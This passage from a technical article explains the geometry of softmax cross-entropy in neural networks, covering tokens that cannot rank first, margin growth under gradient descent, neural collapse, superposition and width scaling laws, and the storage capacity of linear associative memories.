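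These counts are rough. In a ten-dimensional check, the method found only 68 per cent of the interior words, though nearly all the words it flagged were interior. At the full widths there was no exact answer to compare with, and Demeter and colleagues had tuned the threshold to flag at least 1,000 words. In the model with the fewest flagged words, the 500 with the highest peak probabilities had an average peak of 40 per cent. This is close enough to the 50 per cent ceiling for words that can never rank first that some of them may well have been able to do so.

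The flagged words did have low probabilities in the smaller models, and mixing in predictions from a simple model of three-word sequences considerably improved the predictions for them. In one model of width 100, this reduced the flagged words' test perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy, from 645.6 to 306.7. Perplexity over all words fell only slightly, from 67.4 to 67.0.

Demeter and colleagues argue that biases leave the bound in place. The biases in their models were small, but the general claim is too strong, because giving the pentagon's sixth class a bias of 5 raises its probability to 0.97 when h is zero. Grivas and colleagues therefore include biases in their test. For each class, they check whether any h within a bounded range satisfies all the inequalities that would put the class first. A quick search settles most cases, and linear programming, which can prove that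 no solution exists, settles the rest.

They tested 150 public models and found tokens that could not win in 13:

| Models | Number tested | Number with affected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, GPT-2) | 7 | 0 |
| Helsinki translation models | 32 | 13 |
| Other translation models | 111 | 0 |

The 13 models had between 1 and 184 such tokens each. For three models, the final count is higher than the number the quick search left unresolved, so the individual counts may be inaccurate. Nearly all the tokens were single characters, stray Unicode sequences or other rare fragments, and only two were recognizable word stems. Grivas and colleagues do not expect these tokens to affect translation quality. The tokens still have nonzero probability, so a system that samples its output could produce them.

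Width alone does not explain the difference between the models. All the Helsinki models have 512 dimensions, yet some of the unaffected translation models have only 256. Grivas and colleagues expect that, with random weights and 10,000 classes, every class will be able to rank first once the width exceeds about 30. Training must therefore have arranged the vectors in a way that keeps the affected tokens from ranking first. Rare tokens are the most at risk because, as Demeter and colleagues note, infrequent words often have short vectors, which are more likely to fall inside the hull.

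Later work has not found the problem to be common. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the Grivas test to two more language models and found no token that could never rank first. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) shows how to look for such tokens in a commercial model using only its outputs.

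## How the loss fades as margins grow

The pentagon's cross-entropy is close to zero by a = 10, although its angles never change. Training follows the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each output or weight. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks along with the loss, while the squared-error gradient grows with the interference. Almost all of the remaining cross-entropy gradient falls on the closest competing classes, so training continues to push those classes apart.

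### The two gradients

Another way to write the cross-entropy on one input is log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_y. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to zₖ is exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the probability pₖ. The term −z_y contributes −1 if k is the correct class and nothing otherwise. If the target tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the gradients with respect to zₖ are

cross-entropy: pₖ − tₖ

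squared error: 2(zₖ − tₖ)

The squared-error gradient is proportional to the remaining error in the raw output and has no upper limit. The cross-entropy gradient is the remaining error in a probability, so its size never exceeds 1. The table gives both gradients for the pentagon when class 1 is correct.

| Scale a | Cross-entropy: correct class | Cross-entropy: each neighbour | Cross-entropy: each distant class | Squared error: correct class | Squared error: each neighbour | Squared error: each distant class |
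|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.571 | 0.215 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.62 | −1.62 |
| 2 | −0.357 | 0.161 | 0.017 | 2 | 1.24 | −3.24 |
| 5 | −0.060 | 0.030 | 0.0001 | 8 | 3.09 | −8.09 |
| 10 | −0.002 | 0.001 | 0.00000001 | 18 | 6.18 | −16.18 |

Gradient descent moves each logit opposite to its gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the logit. At a = 10, each neighbour's overlap with the correct class is still 0.309. Squared error pushes the neighbour's logit down with a gradient of 6.18, about 6,000 times the cross-entropy gradient. It also pushes the correct logit down from 10 towards 1 and the distant logits up towards zero. Cross-entropy pushes the correct logit up and the distant logits down, but at this point only very weakly.

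### Why the logits keep growing

Every competitor adds a positive term exp(−mₖ) to the sum inside the cross-entropy, so the loss is above zero at any finite scale. Its derivative with respect to the scale is

−Σₖ≠y pₖmₖ/a

This derivative is negative whenever all the margins are positive. Once the correct class has the highest logit for every training input, lengthening the vectors always lowers the cross-entropy, so no finite weights minimize it. For the pentagon at a = 10, the derivative is −0.0014. With squared error and tied readouts it is +48, which pushes the scale back down.

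Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, observed this growth in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. After the networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy, the updates aligned with the existing weights, reaching a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. Such updates scale up the logits without changing any prediction.

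On these tasks, test accuracy often stays low long after the network has memorized the training data. Prieto and colleagues built an optimizer that removes the part of each gradient parallel to the weights, and networks trained with it generalized without the usual delay. This is good evidence that the growth in scale contributed to the delay. However, the tasks are unusually easy to memorize, so the growth starts early.

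### The maximum-margin limit

Besides lengthening the class vectors, gradient descent also turns them, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where they end up. Their multiclass theorem assumes that the layer's vectors stay fixed while gradient descent trains the class vectors, and that some choice of class vectors ranks every training input correctly. It also assumes a small constant step size and no weight decay. For almost all such datasets, and from any starting point, class vector k after t steps is

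wₖ(t) = ŵₖ log t + a remainder that stays bounded

The vectors ŵₖ have the smallest total squared length that gives every training input a margin of at least 1 over every competitor. Equivalently, when scaled together to a fixed total squared length, they make the smallest margin as large as possible. They are the solution of a multiclass support vector machine, an older type of classifier that maximizes the margin explicitly.

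When a margin m is large, its gradient is roughly proportional to exp(−m), so m grows at a rate proportional to exp(−m) and exp(m) grows at a roughly constant rate. Over t steps, the margin therefore grows like log t, and the loss falls like 1/t. If, for example, the layer's vectors stay at the pentagon's corners and the class vectors start at zero, symmetry keeps each class vector parallel to its own corner, and ŵₖ has length 1.447. Reaching a smallest margin of 13.8 then takes about a thousand times as many steps as reaching 6.9.

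The directions of the class vectors also converge slowly. Late in training, the inputs with the smallest margins supply nearly all of the gradient, which turns the class vectors to increase those margins. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t for almost all datasets, so the loss can be tiny while the angles are still changing.

A similar pattern appeared in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, although the theorem does not cover networks whose earlier layers are still learning. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, the length of the last layer's weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5, and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The error on held-out images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, but the loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because a larger scale increases the loss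 on misclassified images. Most of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 400 passes, which brought the error down to 9.1 per cent, so this run is weak evidence that the later growth was useful.

The limit also depends on the optimizer. In an example by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, classified all the training data correctly but did not approach the same maximum-margin direction. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) extends the theory to Adam with many classes, again with fixed inputs to the classifier. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) defines the maximum margin for a family of norms, which are ways of measuring the size of the weights.

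### How the closest classes come to dominate

The competitors' gradients add up to the same size as the correct class's gradient. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, write the share of competitor k as

exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ≠y exp(zⱼ)

In the pentagon, the two neighbours together make up half of the total at a = 0, 75 per cent at a = 1 and 99.6 per cent at a = 5, so the distant classes soon have almost no effect.

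This concentration limits how much overlap cross-entropy tolerates. Suppose two of the five classes move to 60 degrees apart and the other four gaps widen to 75 degrees. The average cross-entropy is then 1.8 times that of the regular pentagon at a = 10, and about 62 times at a = 30. At a = 10, for an input from either crowded class, the push away from the closer neighbour is 11 times as strong as the push away from the other. The loss is small in both arrangements, but the gradient still pushes the classes toward equal gaps.

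Squared error barely distinguishes the two arrangements. With unit vectors and tied readouts, each correct output is exactly 1, and the total squared error over the five inputs is the sum of all squared overlaps:

Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The average squared error per input is 1.507 for the uneven arrangement and 1.5 for the pentagon. It is also exactly 1.5 if three classes form a triangle, a fourth shares a direction with one of them, and the fifth is perpendicular to that direction. The perpendicular pairs make up for the complete overlap between two classes. They cannot do so under cross-entropy, because the tie between the two overlapping classes keeps the loss on their inputs at 0.693 or more at every scale.

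This concentration depends on the exponential function. If each competitor's term were a power of its margin, such as 1/m², multiplying all the margins by ten would divide every term by 100 and leave the shares unchanged. Similarly, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent on linear networks approaches the maximum-margin direction for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of the margin, but not for losses with heavier tails.

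### Softmax codes

When the layer's vectors can also move, training can optimize the whole arrangement. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes the best arrangement at large scale. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears late in training in classifiers with enough dimensions for their classes. All inputs of a class end up at nearly the same point in the last layer, and these points form a regular simplex. A regular simplex in d dimensions has at most d + 1 points, so more classes need another arrangement.

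Jiang and colleagues define a softmax code as a set of n unit class vectors in d dimensions that makes the smallest distance from any vector to the convex hull of the others as large as possible. This distance is also a margin. For a unit vector h, the smallest margin of class k at unit scale is the minimum of (wₖ − wⱼ)·h over the other classes j. When wₖ lies outside the hull of the others, the best choice of h makes this minimum equal to the distance from wₖ to the hull. For the pentagon, the distance and the smallest margin are both 0.691.

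Their theorem treats the layer's vectors as free variables, as Tirer and Bruna's analysis does. It also assumes class and layer vectors of length one, the same number of examples in every class, and no biases. Dividing the logits by a temperature τ sets the scale at a = 1/τ. As τ approaches zero, the smallest margin in the training set determines which arrangements are best. Every limit of cross-entropy minimizers therefore maximizes that margin, and its class vectors form a softmax code.

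In two dimensions, a softmax code is always evenly spaced around the circle, so for five classes it is the regular pentagon. This settles the choice that squared error leaves open. Jiang and colleagues also give the best smallest distance in two other cases:

| Number of classes | Arrangement | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| n ≤ d + 1 | Regular simplex | n/(n − 1) |
| d + 1 < n ≤ 2d | For example, unit vectors along the axes, in both directions | 1 |

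A third dimension raises the smallest margin for five classes from 0.691 to 1, and a fourth raises it to 1.25. For larger n, the smallest margin usually has no simple formula.

All inputs of a class collapse to one point if that class has the smallest distance. A class with more room, which Jiang and colleagues call a rattler, need not collapse. The class vectors match the layer's vectors exactly if softmax codes are the same as the arrangements that maximize the smallest distance between any two vectors, and neither has rattlers. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two kinds of arrangement agree for d = 2 and for n ≤ d + 1, and conjecture that they always do. None of these results shows that training reaches the best arrangement.

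Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 image classifier on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 with only 10 dimensions in its last layer. At low temperatures, the variation within classes shrank towards zero, the class vectors lined up with the class averages, and the smallest distance approached the best value found by a numerical search. Low temperatures also gave the highest test accuracy. The measures moved in the same direction for 200 classes in 10 dimensions and for 10,000 faces in 512 dimensions, where the final smallest distance rose steadily as the temperature fell.

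A softmax code does not determine which class goes in which position. For automobiles, cats, dogs and trucks in two dimensions, the best arrangement is a square, and all five training runs put cats next to dogs. When Jiang and colleagues fixed the class vectors with cats and dogs at opposite corners, test accuracy was 89.95 per cent, compared with 91.90 and 92.13 for the other two assignments. With six classes, the best and worst of the three tested assignments differed by 5.6 percentage points. All assignments have the same smallest margin, so accuracy must also depend on how easily the earlier layers can produce the required vectors.

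### What sets the final scale

Weight decay stops the growth. Suppose the pentagon's five class vectors and five layer vectors keep their angles and all have length √a, and the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of their squared lengths. The total to minimize is then

cross-entropy(a) + 5λa

The minimum is at a = 8.1 for λ = 0.001, where the smallest margin is 5.6, and at a = 11.5 for λ = 0.0001, where it is 7.9. Dividing λ by ten again would add another 2.3 to the margin. Even very weak weight decay therefore keeps the scale moderate, because the benefit of increasing a further shrinks exponentially while the added penalty stays the same.

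Weight decay also changes the arrangement. In a two-dimensional test with 30 classes from CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues found that the vectors had unequal lengths and uneven spacing, although the classes were equally common. When they fixed all the lengths, the spacing became even. They saw the same difference when they optimized the vectors without a network. Cross-entropy therefore does not always produce the evenly spaced circle, which is a result for fixed lengths and low temperature.

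With Adam, the updates fade much later than the gradient. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size, plus a small constant ε. The update stays nearly constant until the gradient is about as small as ε. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculate where weight decay then balances the update. They combine all competitors into one margin, m = −log Σₖ≠y exp(−mₖ), which is 6.2 for the pentagon at a = 10. The balance is at about

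m = log(1/ε)

They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 31 with a weight-decay coefficient of 1, and the margin levelled off close to the predicted value:

| ε | Predicted margin | Final margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 17.9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 36.8 |

In a related experiment without weight decay, the margins kept rising past the predicted values. The formula omits the weight decay coefficient because it was 1. In the derivation, the gradient at the balance point is proportional to this coefficient, so reducing the coefficient to 0.1 would raise the margin by roughly 2.3.

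These measurements used a corrected version of the loss, because ordinary software rounds it to exactly zero at finite margins. Computing the probability of the correct class involves adding exp(−m) to 1, and rounding drops exp(−m) from the sum when it is small enough. According to Barron and colleagues, this happens above m = 5.5 in the 16-bit format bfloat16 and above m = 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic. The pentagon's loss is therefore zero at a = 10 in bfloat16, and it becomes zero at about a = 25 in 32-bit arithmetic.

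The gradient of the correct logit also becomes zero, but the gradients of the competing logits do not. With Adam, this imbalance can cause sudden jumps in the loss. In the 32-bit experiment with ε = 10⁻⁸, average test accuracy was 94.3 per cent with the ordinary loss and 100 per cent with the corrected one. Barron and colleagues note that such extreme margins are uncommon in large-scale training.

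For face recognition, Wang and colleagues fix the lengths of both the layer's vectors and the class vectors, so training cannot change the scale. If only the layer's vectors have a fixed length, the class vectors can still lengthen. The scale can also grow if the length is trainable. *Crystal Loss and Quality Pooling for Unconstrained Face Verification and Recognition* (2018) reports that a trainable length for the layer's vectors became large and that a smaller fixed length worked better, but that training did not converge when the length was very small.

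When lengths are fixed, the temperature determines how far the loss can fade and how strongly the closest competitors dominate. Wang and Liu tested both extremes of temperature in contrastive learning, where a network learns to match two altered versions of the same image and every other image is a competitor. The network learned nothing useful with a loss that counted only the single closest competitor. A loss that weighted all competitors equally did much worse than the usual one, but its results became comparable when they restricted it to the closest competitors.

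Very low temperatures have another disadvantage in contrastive learning, because the closest competitor is often another picture of the same kind of object. Pushing it away spreads the vectors more evenly but separates images that belong together. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Liu found that a temperature of 0.2 kept similar images in clusters better than 0.07 did. In ordinary classification, every competitor is a wrong answer, which may be why low temperatures improved accuracy in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

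## When the target is a probability distribution

Saturation depends on each input having one certain answer. In language modelling, several continuations can be right. After "I like", for example, the next word might be "cats" or "dogs". The gaps between the logits then have finite correct values, and interference that shifts them raises the loss.

### Logits with finite correct values

A training text supplies one next token at each position, but the same context can recur with different continuations. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) therefore rewrites cross-entropy as an average over distinct contexts. If token k follows a context with probability tₖ and the network predicts pₖ, the average cross-entropy for that context is

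−Σₖ tₖ log pₖ = −Σₖ tₖ log tₖ + Σₖ tₖ log(tₖ/pₖ)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the target, which no network can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the excess loss from predicting the wrong distribution. It is zero only if pₖ = tₖ for every token, so the ideal logits are log tₖ plus any constant.

Soft targets create the same situation in a classifier. Suppose that the target gives 0.98 to the correct class and 0.005 to each of the other four. The correct logit should then lead by log(0.98/0.005), or 5.28, and no more. For the pentagon at scale a, the cross-entropy becomes

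log(1 + 2exp(−0.691a) + 2exp(−1.809a)) + 0.025a

The first term is the loss when the answer is certain. The second grows with the scale, because larger margins take probability away from classes that should keep some. The total is lowest at a = 5.8, where it exceeds the entropy by 0.055. At a = 10 the excess is 0.126, although the first term is only 0.002. With the pentagon's class vectors, no other choice of layer vector brings the excess below 0.055. Matching all five such targets exactly requires four dimensions.

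Negative interference lowers the loss when the answer is certain, but it distorts the predicted probabilities when the target is a distribution. At the best scale, the pentagon gives 0.964 to the correct class, 0.018 to each neighbour and 0.00003 to each distant class. The ranking is right, but the probabilities are poorly calibrated, meaning they do not match how often each outcome occurs. The neighbours are too likely and the distant classes too unlikely, so changing the scale cannot correct both.

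Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, trained a softmax layer with 32 inputs and 128 classes to match the probabilities of a fixed "teacher" layer. Let the teacher's logits have standard deviation β* and the student's β. If the two sets of weights are proportional and both scales are large, the leading terms of their formula for the excess loss combine to

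c(β* − β)² / (ββ*²)

where c is a constant. Well below the teacher's scale, this is about c/β, and gradient descent reduces it in proportion to t^(−1/3), where t is training time. Near the teacher's scale, the excess depends on the square of the remaining difference, so further growth beyond β* raises the loss.

### The cost of a small error

Now let interference add an error eₖ to each ideal logit. As *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) notes for a general change of logits, this multiplies each probability by exp(eₖ) and then rescales them to sum to one. The excess loss is therefore exactly

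log Σₖ tₖ exp(eₖ) − Σₖ tₖeₖ

For small errors, exp(eₖ) is about 1 + eₖ + eₖ²/2. Substituting this and expanding the logarithm to second order cancels the first-order terms and leaves

excess loss ≈ ½ [Σₖ tₖeₖ² − (Σₖ tₖeₖ)²]

The bracket is the variance of the errors under the true distribution. Cross-entropy is therefore locally a squared error that weights each logit's error by the true probability of its class, after subtracting the average error, which would shift all logits equally. The variance equals the sum of tⱼtₖ(eⱼ − eₖ)² over all pairs of classes, so an error in the gap between two logits matters most when both classes are likely.

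The first-order terms cancel only on average. An identity in *DV-Lens* (2026) gives the change in loss for a single observed token y as

Σₖ tₖeₖ − e_y + excess loss

when the original probabilities are correct. A change in the logits may therefore help on one occurrence of a context and hurt on another. Averaging over the possible tokens removes the first two terms.

If the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance s², the average excess is

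(s²/2) × (1 − Σₖ tₖ²)

The factor in brackets is zero when one class is certain, 0.0395 for the target with one class at 0.98, and 0.8 for five equally likely classes. With s = 0.5, the excess is about 0.005 for the 0.98 target and 0.1 for the equally likely classes. The same errors add 5s², or 1.25, to a squared error on the logits in both cases. Cross-entropy therefore still tolerates interference when one class is nearly certain, but the same interference adds about twenty times as much to the loss when all five are equally likely.

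Random training labels produce an error of the same kind. Zucchet and colleagues consider k equally likely tokens, where each training step shows only one of them. The sampled tokens scatter the k logits around their common value. At a learning rate of 1, the variance settles at (k − 1)/(2k), and the resulting excess loss is half of that, (k − 1)/(4k). The excess loss is zero for a single certain token and approaches 0.25 as k grows.

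### Large errors and long tails

The approximation treats positive and negative errors alike, but large positive and negative errors increase the loss by very different amounts. The table gives the exact excess when the only error is on one of the classes with probability 0.005.

| Error in its logit | Exact excess loss | Half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.020 | 0.062 |
| −1 | 0.0018 | 0.0025 |
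| 1 | 0.0036 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.527 | 0.062 |

An error of 5 nearly closes the correct gap and gives the unlikely class 43 per cent of the probability, whereas an error of −5 can remove only the 0.005 that the class should have. *DV-Lens* proves that, for errors of any size, the excess is at most twice the largest absolute error, so it eventually grows no faster than linearly.

Many unlikely competitors cause another problem. Suppose one token has probability 0.98 and a very large number of others share the remaining 0.02. Each has a negligible effect, but their costs add up. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, and the likely token has none, the excess approaches

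log(0.98 + 0.02exp(s²/2))

With s = 1 this is 0.013, close to the half-variance approximation of 0.010. With s = 3 it is 1.02, while the approximation gives 0.09, and the likely token's probability falls to 0.35. In a large vocabulary, some errors are several times the standard deviation, and the exponential gives these most of the weight. The approximation can therefore fail even when the average error is modest.

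The formula does not cover tokens whose true probability is zero. Their ideal logits are infinitely low, so any finite logits give them some probability. Zucchet and colleagues measured this effect in a small transformer trained on text generated from known three-word statistics, which let them compare its predictions with the true probabilities. Among contexts that occurred equally often, those with more plausible continuations had a larger excess loss, and the network consistently gave too much probability to words that could not follow.

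Widening the network's layers greatly improved predictions for ambiguous contexts but made little difference when the next word was certain. This is good evidence that a distribution needs more width than a single answer. But training on the full distributions instead of sampled words had a similar effect, so a high loss on an ambiguous context is not by itself evidence of interference. Zucchet and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the language model OLMo-2 1B with the larger OLMo-2 13B. That comparison is less direct because it used the larger model as a stand-in for the true distribution.

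### A loss inversely proportional to width

These calculations take the size of the errors as given. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose a rule for how interference shrinks as width increases. They use it to explain part of the scaling laws of language models, which describe the regular fall in loss as models grow.

They started from the 2022 toy model, with its ReLU and squared error, and gave the features unequal frequencies. Their largest experiments had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, with one active feature per input on average. They controlled superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay left many features unrepresented, while a modified version that pushed every feature vector towards length one made the network represent all of them.

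When the network dropped features, the loss depended on how often those features occurred. When it represented all of them, the loss fell roughly as 1/d for three quite different frequency distributions, with fitted exponents of 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05. In smaller experiments, the loss fell more steeply when the frequencies were very uneven.

Borobia and colleagues proved that the total squared interference among n unit vectors in d dimensions is at least n(n − d)/d. When n is much larger than d, the average squared cosine between the vectors is therefore at least about 1/d. Squared error should also fall as 1/d when d increases.

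The argument leaves out much of what the network does to reduce interference. With 10,240 unit vectors in 1,024 dimensions, the squared interference from one active feature adds up to at least 9 before the ReLU. Returning zero for every feature would give an error of only 1, so the ReLU and negative biases must remove most of the interference. Liu and colleagues did not solve for the optimal weights, but they argue that removing this interference does not change the exponent, and the results from the trained networks are consistent with that.

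They then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its vector in the output layer (the language-model head) as the feature's direction. The average squared cosine between token vectors roughly followed 1/d, though they did not fit a line to the noisy data. Random vectors have the same average, so this is weak evidence about training, but it does show that the token vectors are not crowded into a small part of the space.

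For the loss, they tested the models on four text collections and fitted

loss = C/d^α + a constant for each model family and text collection

The exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04. A separate estimate from published results for the Chinchilla models gave 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are slightly below the predicted value of 1.

### From squared overlaps to cross-entropy

Language models use cross-entropy, so the prediction needs another step. Liu and colleagues suppose that one token is certain and that the layer's vector points exactly along that token's vector, with length one. If all n token vectors have length r, the loss is

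log(1 + Σⱼ exp(r cos θⱼ − r))

where θⱼ is the angle to competitor j. They expand this for small overlaps. The first-order terms add up to a small amount that they attribute to correlations in the data and treat as independent of width. The second-order part is

½ exp(−r) Σⱼ (r cos θⱼ)² ≈ nr² exp(−r)/(2d)

At fixed n and r, this falls as 1/d, as squared error does.

The weak point in the calculation is r, because when the answer is certain, increasing r drives the loss towards zero at any width. Liu and colleagues recognize this and argue that uncertainty in language limits the lengths, since very long vectors would force nearly all the probability onto one token. The calculation therefore assumes that the answer is certain but needs a scale that comes from uncertainty about the answer.

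The result is also very sensitive to that scale. For 50,000 tokens and 1,000 dimensions, the second-order part is 0.022 at r = 12 and 0.0017 at r = 15. Increasing r from 12 to 12.8 has about the same effect as doubling the width. Liu and colleagues found that the average length of the token vectors changed little with model size, which supports their assumption. But the scale also depends on the length of the layer's vector, which they fix at one.

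The variance formula offers a more direct route. If interference leaves independent errors of variance a²/d in the logits, the average excess loss is

(a²/2d) × (1 − Σₖ tₖ²)

Now the target distribution sets the scale, and the loss falls as 1/d if that scale stays the same across widths. This still assumes that overlaps act as random errors, but training can arrange them to be useful.

The pentagon shows that the loss depends on how the likely classes are arranged. Suppose classes 1 and 2, which are neighbours, are equally likely and the others are impossible. A layer vector halfway between them gives both a logit of 0.809a and every other class −0.309a or less, so the excess loss approaches zero as the scale grows. If classes 1 and 3 are equally likely instead, a vector halfway between them favours class 2. The best possible excess is then 0.82, barely below the 0.92 of a uniform guess.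 The squared overlaps between the class vectors are the same in both cases. "Cats" and "dogs" can therefore benefit from having similar directions, and the average overlap in a language-model head does not determine how much loss it causes.

### What the exponent can identify

An exponent near 1 is consistent with superposition, but other mechanisms predict it too. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, and averaging that noise also gives a loss proportional to 1/width. The fit has 18 adjustable parameters, 16 of them constants for the different model families and text collections. It has no separate term for depth, and wider models in these families usually have more layers, so the exponent may include some of the benefit of depth.

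*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) addresses the depth problem by fitting separate width and depth terms to about 200 Chinchilla results. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. The width exponent makes a loss term close to 1/width more credible, but the paper notes that several theories predict a power law in width.

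Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further, proposing that both exponents are exactly 1 across a wide range of models. They acknowledge that the Pythia models cover too small a range of sizes to be conclusive about width and depth. In the Farseer family, depth is always proportional to width, so the data cannot separate their effects.

If both exponents are 1, the best width and depth should grow at the same rate, each as the cube root of the number of parameters. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers in 152 shapes and found that the best depth grew faster than this, with an exponent of about 0.46, which implies a width exponent of about 0.27 at a fixed number of parameters. The largest models had 50 million parameters, which may be too few for the simple formula to apply.

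## How many associations fit in a weight matrix

Two dimensions can rank any number of classes if every input has exactly the layer vector it needs. But a network has to compute that vector from its input, and its weights limit how many inputs it can do this for. Linear associative memory is the simplest model of this limit. It stores n associations, such as countries and their capitals, in a single d × d matrix W. Association i pairs a key vector kᵢ with a target vector uᵢ. Given key i, the memory outputs Wkᵢ, and the score of target j is

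sⱼᵢ = uⱼ·Wkᵢ

The keys and targets are random and fixed, unlike the class vectors of a trained classifier, so only W can change. Usually, each vector's entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/d. The vectors then have length close to 1, and the dot product of two different vectors has a standard deviation of about 1/√d.

The strictest test of such a memory requires Wkᵢ to equal uᵢ exactly. Top-1 retrieval requires only that target i score higher than the other n − 1 targets when the memory receives key i.

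Even top-1 retrieval is hard when the keys and targets are both fixed. Suppose five keys and five targets both lie at the corners of a regular pentagon. An invertible 2 × 2 matrix can only keep or reverse the order of the keys around the circle, and a non-invertible one puts them all on a line. The memory can therefore store only 10 of the 120 ways of pairing keys with targets, although every target can rank first for some output.

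### Exact output stops at n = d

Each exact association imposes d equations on the d² entries of W, so W has enough entries for d associations. With d or fewer associations, random keys are linearly independent with probability 1, and W = UK⁺ is a solution, where the columns of K are the keys, the columns of U are the targets, and K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K. *Content Addressable Memory Without Catastrophic Forgetting by Heteroassociation with a Fixed Scaffold* (2022) uses this rule in a larger memory and proves that recall through it is perfect as long as the number of patterns does not exceed the input dimension.

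One more key breaks the solution. The first d keys span the whole space, so key d + 1 is a weighted sum of them:

k₍d₊₁₎ = c₁k₁ + … + c_d k_d

Because W is linear, its output for this key has to be c₁u₁ + … + c_d u_d. The new target is random, so the probability that it equals this vector is zero.

When n exceeds d, UK⁺ still gives the lowest squared error, which averages 1 − d/n per association. With ten times as many associations as dimensions, the average error is 0.9, barely better than the error of 1 from always returning zero.

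### Correct ranking continues to about d²/(2 log n)

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that top-1 retrieval works far beyond d. They used one of the oldest storage rules, which adds up one outer product per association:

W = u₁k₁ᵀ + … + uₙkₙᵀ

An outer product uₗkₗᵀ is the matrix of all products of an entry of uₗ with an entry of kₗ. Nichani and colleagues showed that this memory retrieves every target, with high probability, if d² exceeds n times some power of log n. They attribute the increase in capacity, from about d associations to about d², to choosing the target from a fixed list instead of reproducing it exactly. The result requires every key to have a different target. If many keys share a target, the capacity can fall back to d.

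The size of the interference gives a more precise estimate. For the outer-product memory, the score of target j given key i is

sⱼᵢ = Σₗ (uⱼ·uₗ)(kₗ·kᵢ)

For the correct target, the term with l = i is the squared length of uᵢ times that of kᵢ, or about 1. Almost all the other terms, for correct and incorrect targets alike, multiply two dot products that each have a standard deviation of 1/√d. Each term therefore has a standard deviation of 1/d, and n of them add up to a score with a standard deviation of about √n/d. The largest of n normal variables is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above their mean. The correct target should therefore come first as long as

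√(2 log n) × √n/d < 1, or d² > 2n log n

where the logarithm is natural. For d = 1,000, exact output allows 1,000 associations, while this formula gives about 46,500.

At that size, each competing score has a standard deviation of 0.216, and the largest is about 1. The squares of all the competing scores for one key add up to about 2,160, compared with 1 for the correct score. Squared error counts that whole sum, but whether the correct score ranks first depends only on the largest competing score.

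*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim et al., 2026) proves that 2 is the exact constant for the best possible matrix. The probability that some matrix W retrieves every target approaches 1 if d²/(n log n) stays above 2 as n and d grow, and approaches 0 if the ratio stays below 2, even when W can depend on the keys and targets in any way.

*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) gives a separate argument for the logarithm that doesn't involve the largest competitor. A matrix chosen without regard to the associations ranks a given target first with probability 1/n. If the n associations were independent, it would get all of them right with probability n⁻ⁿ, or exp(−n log n). Because this probability is so small, adjusting the matrix's d² entries can make every association correct only if d² is at least of order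 n log n. This argument gives the scaling but not the constant.

### From a typical key to every key

The estimate of 2n log n describes a typical key in the outer-product memory. Retrieving all n targets with that memory takes more room, because interference changes the correct scores too. The margin between a correct score and one competitor has an average of 1 and a variance of about 2n/d², so it is negative with a probability of roughly exp(−d²/4n). There are about n² such margins, and all of them are likely to be positive only if

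d² > 8n log n

Barnfield and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient and state that the constant cannot be improved for this memory. At d = 1,000, the condition allows about 13,200 associations.

The construction reaches the constant 2 by repairing the few keys that fail. It stores an ordinary outer-product memory in most of the coordinates and reserves a small share for repairs. It then calculates every key's smallest margin and, for keys whose margins are negative or too small, adds outer products in the reserved coordinates, weighted by the shortfall. The fraction of keys that need this approaches zero as n grows. The reserved coordinates are independent of the others, so the repairs add little new interference.

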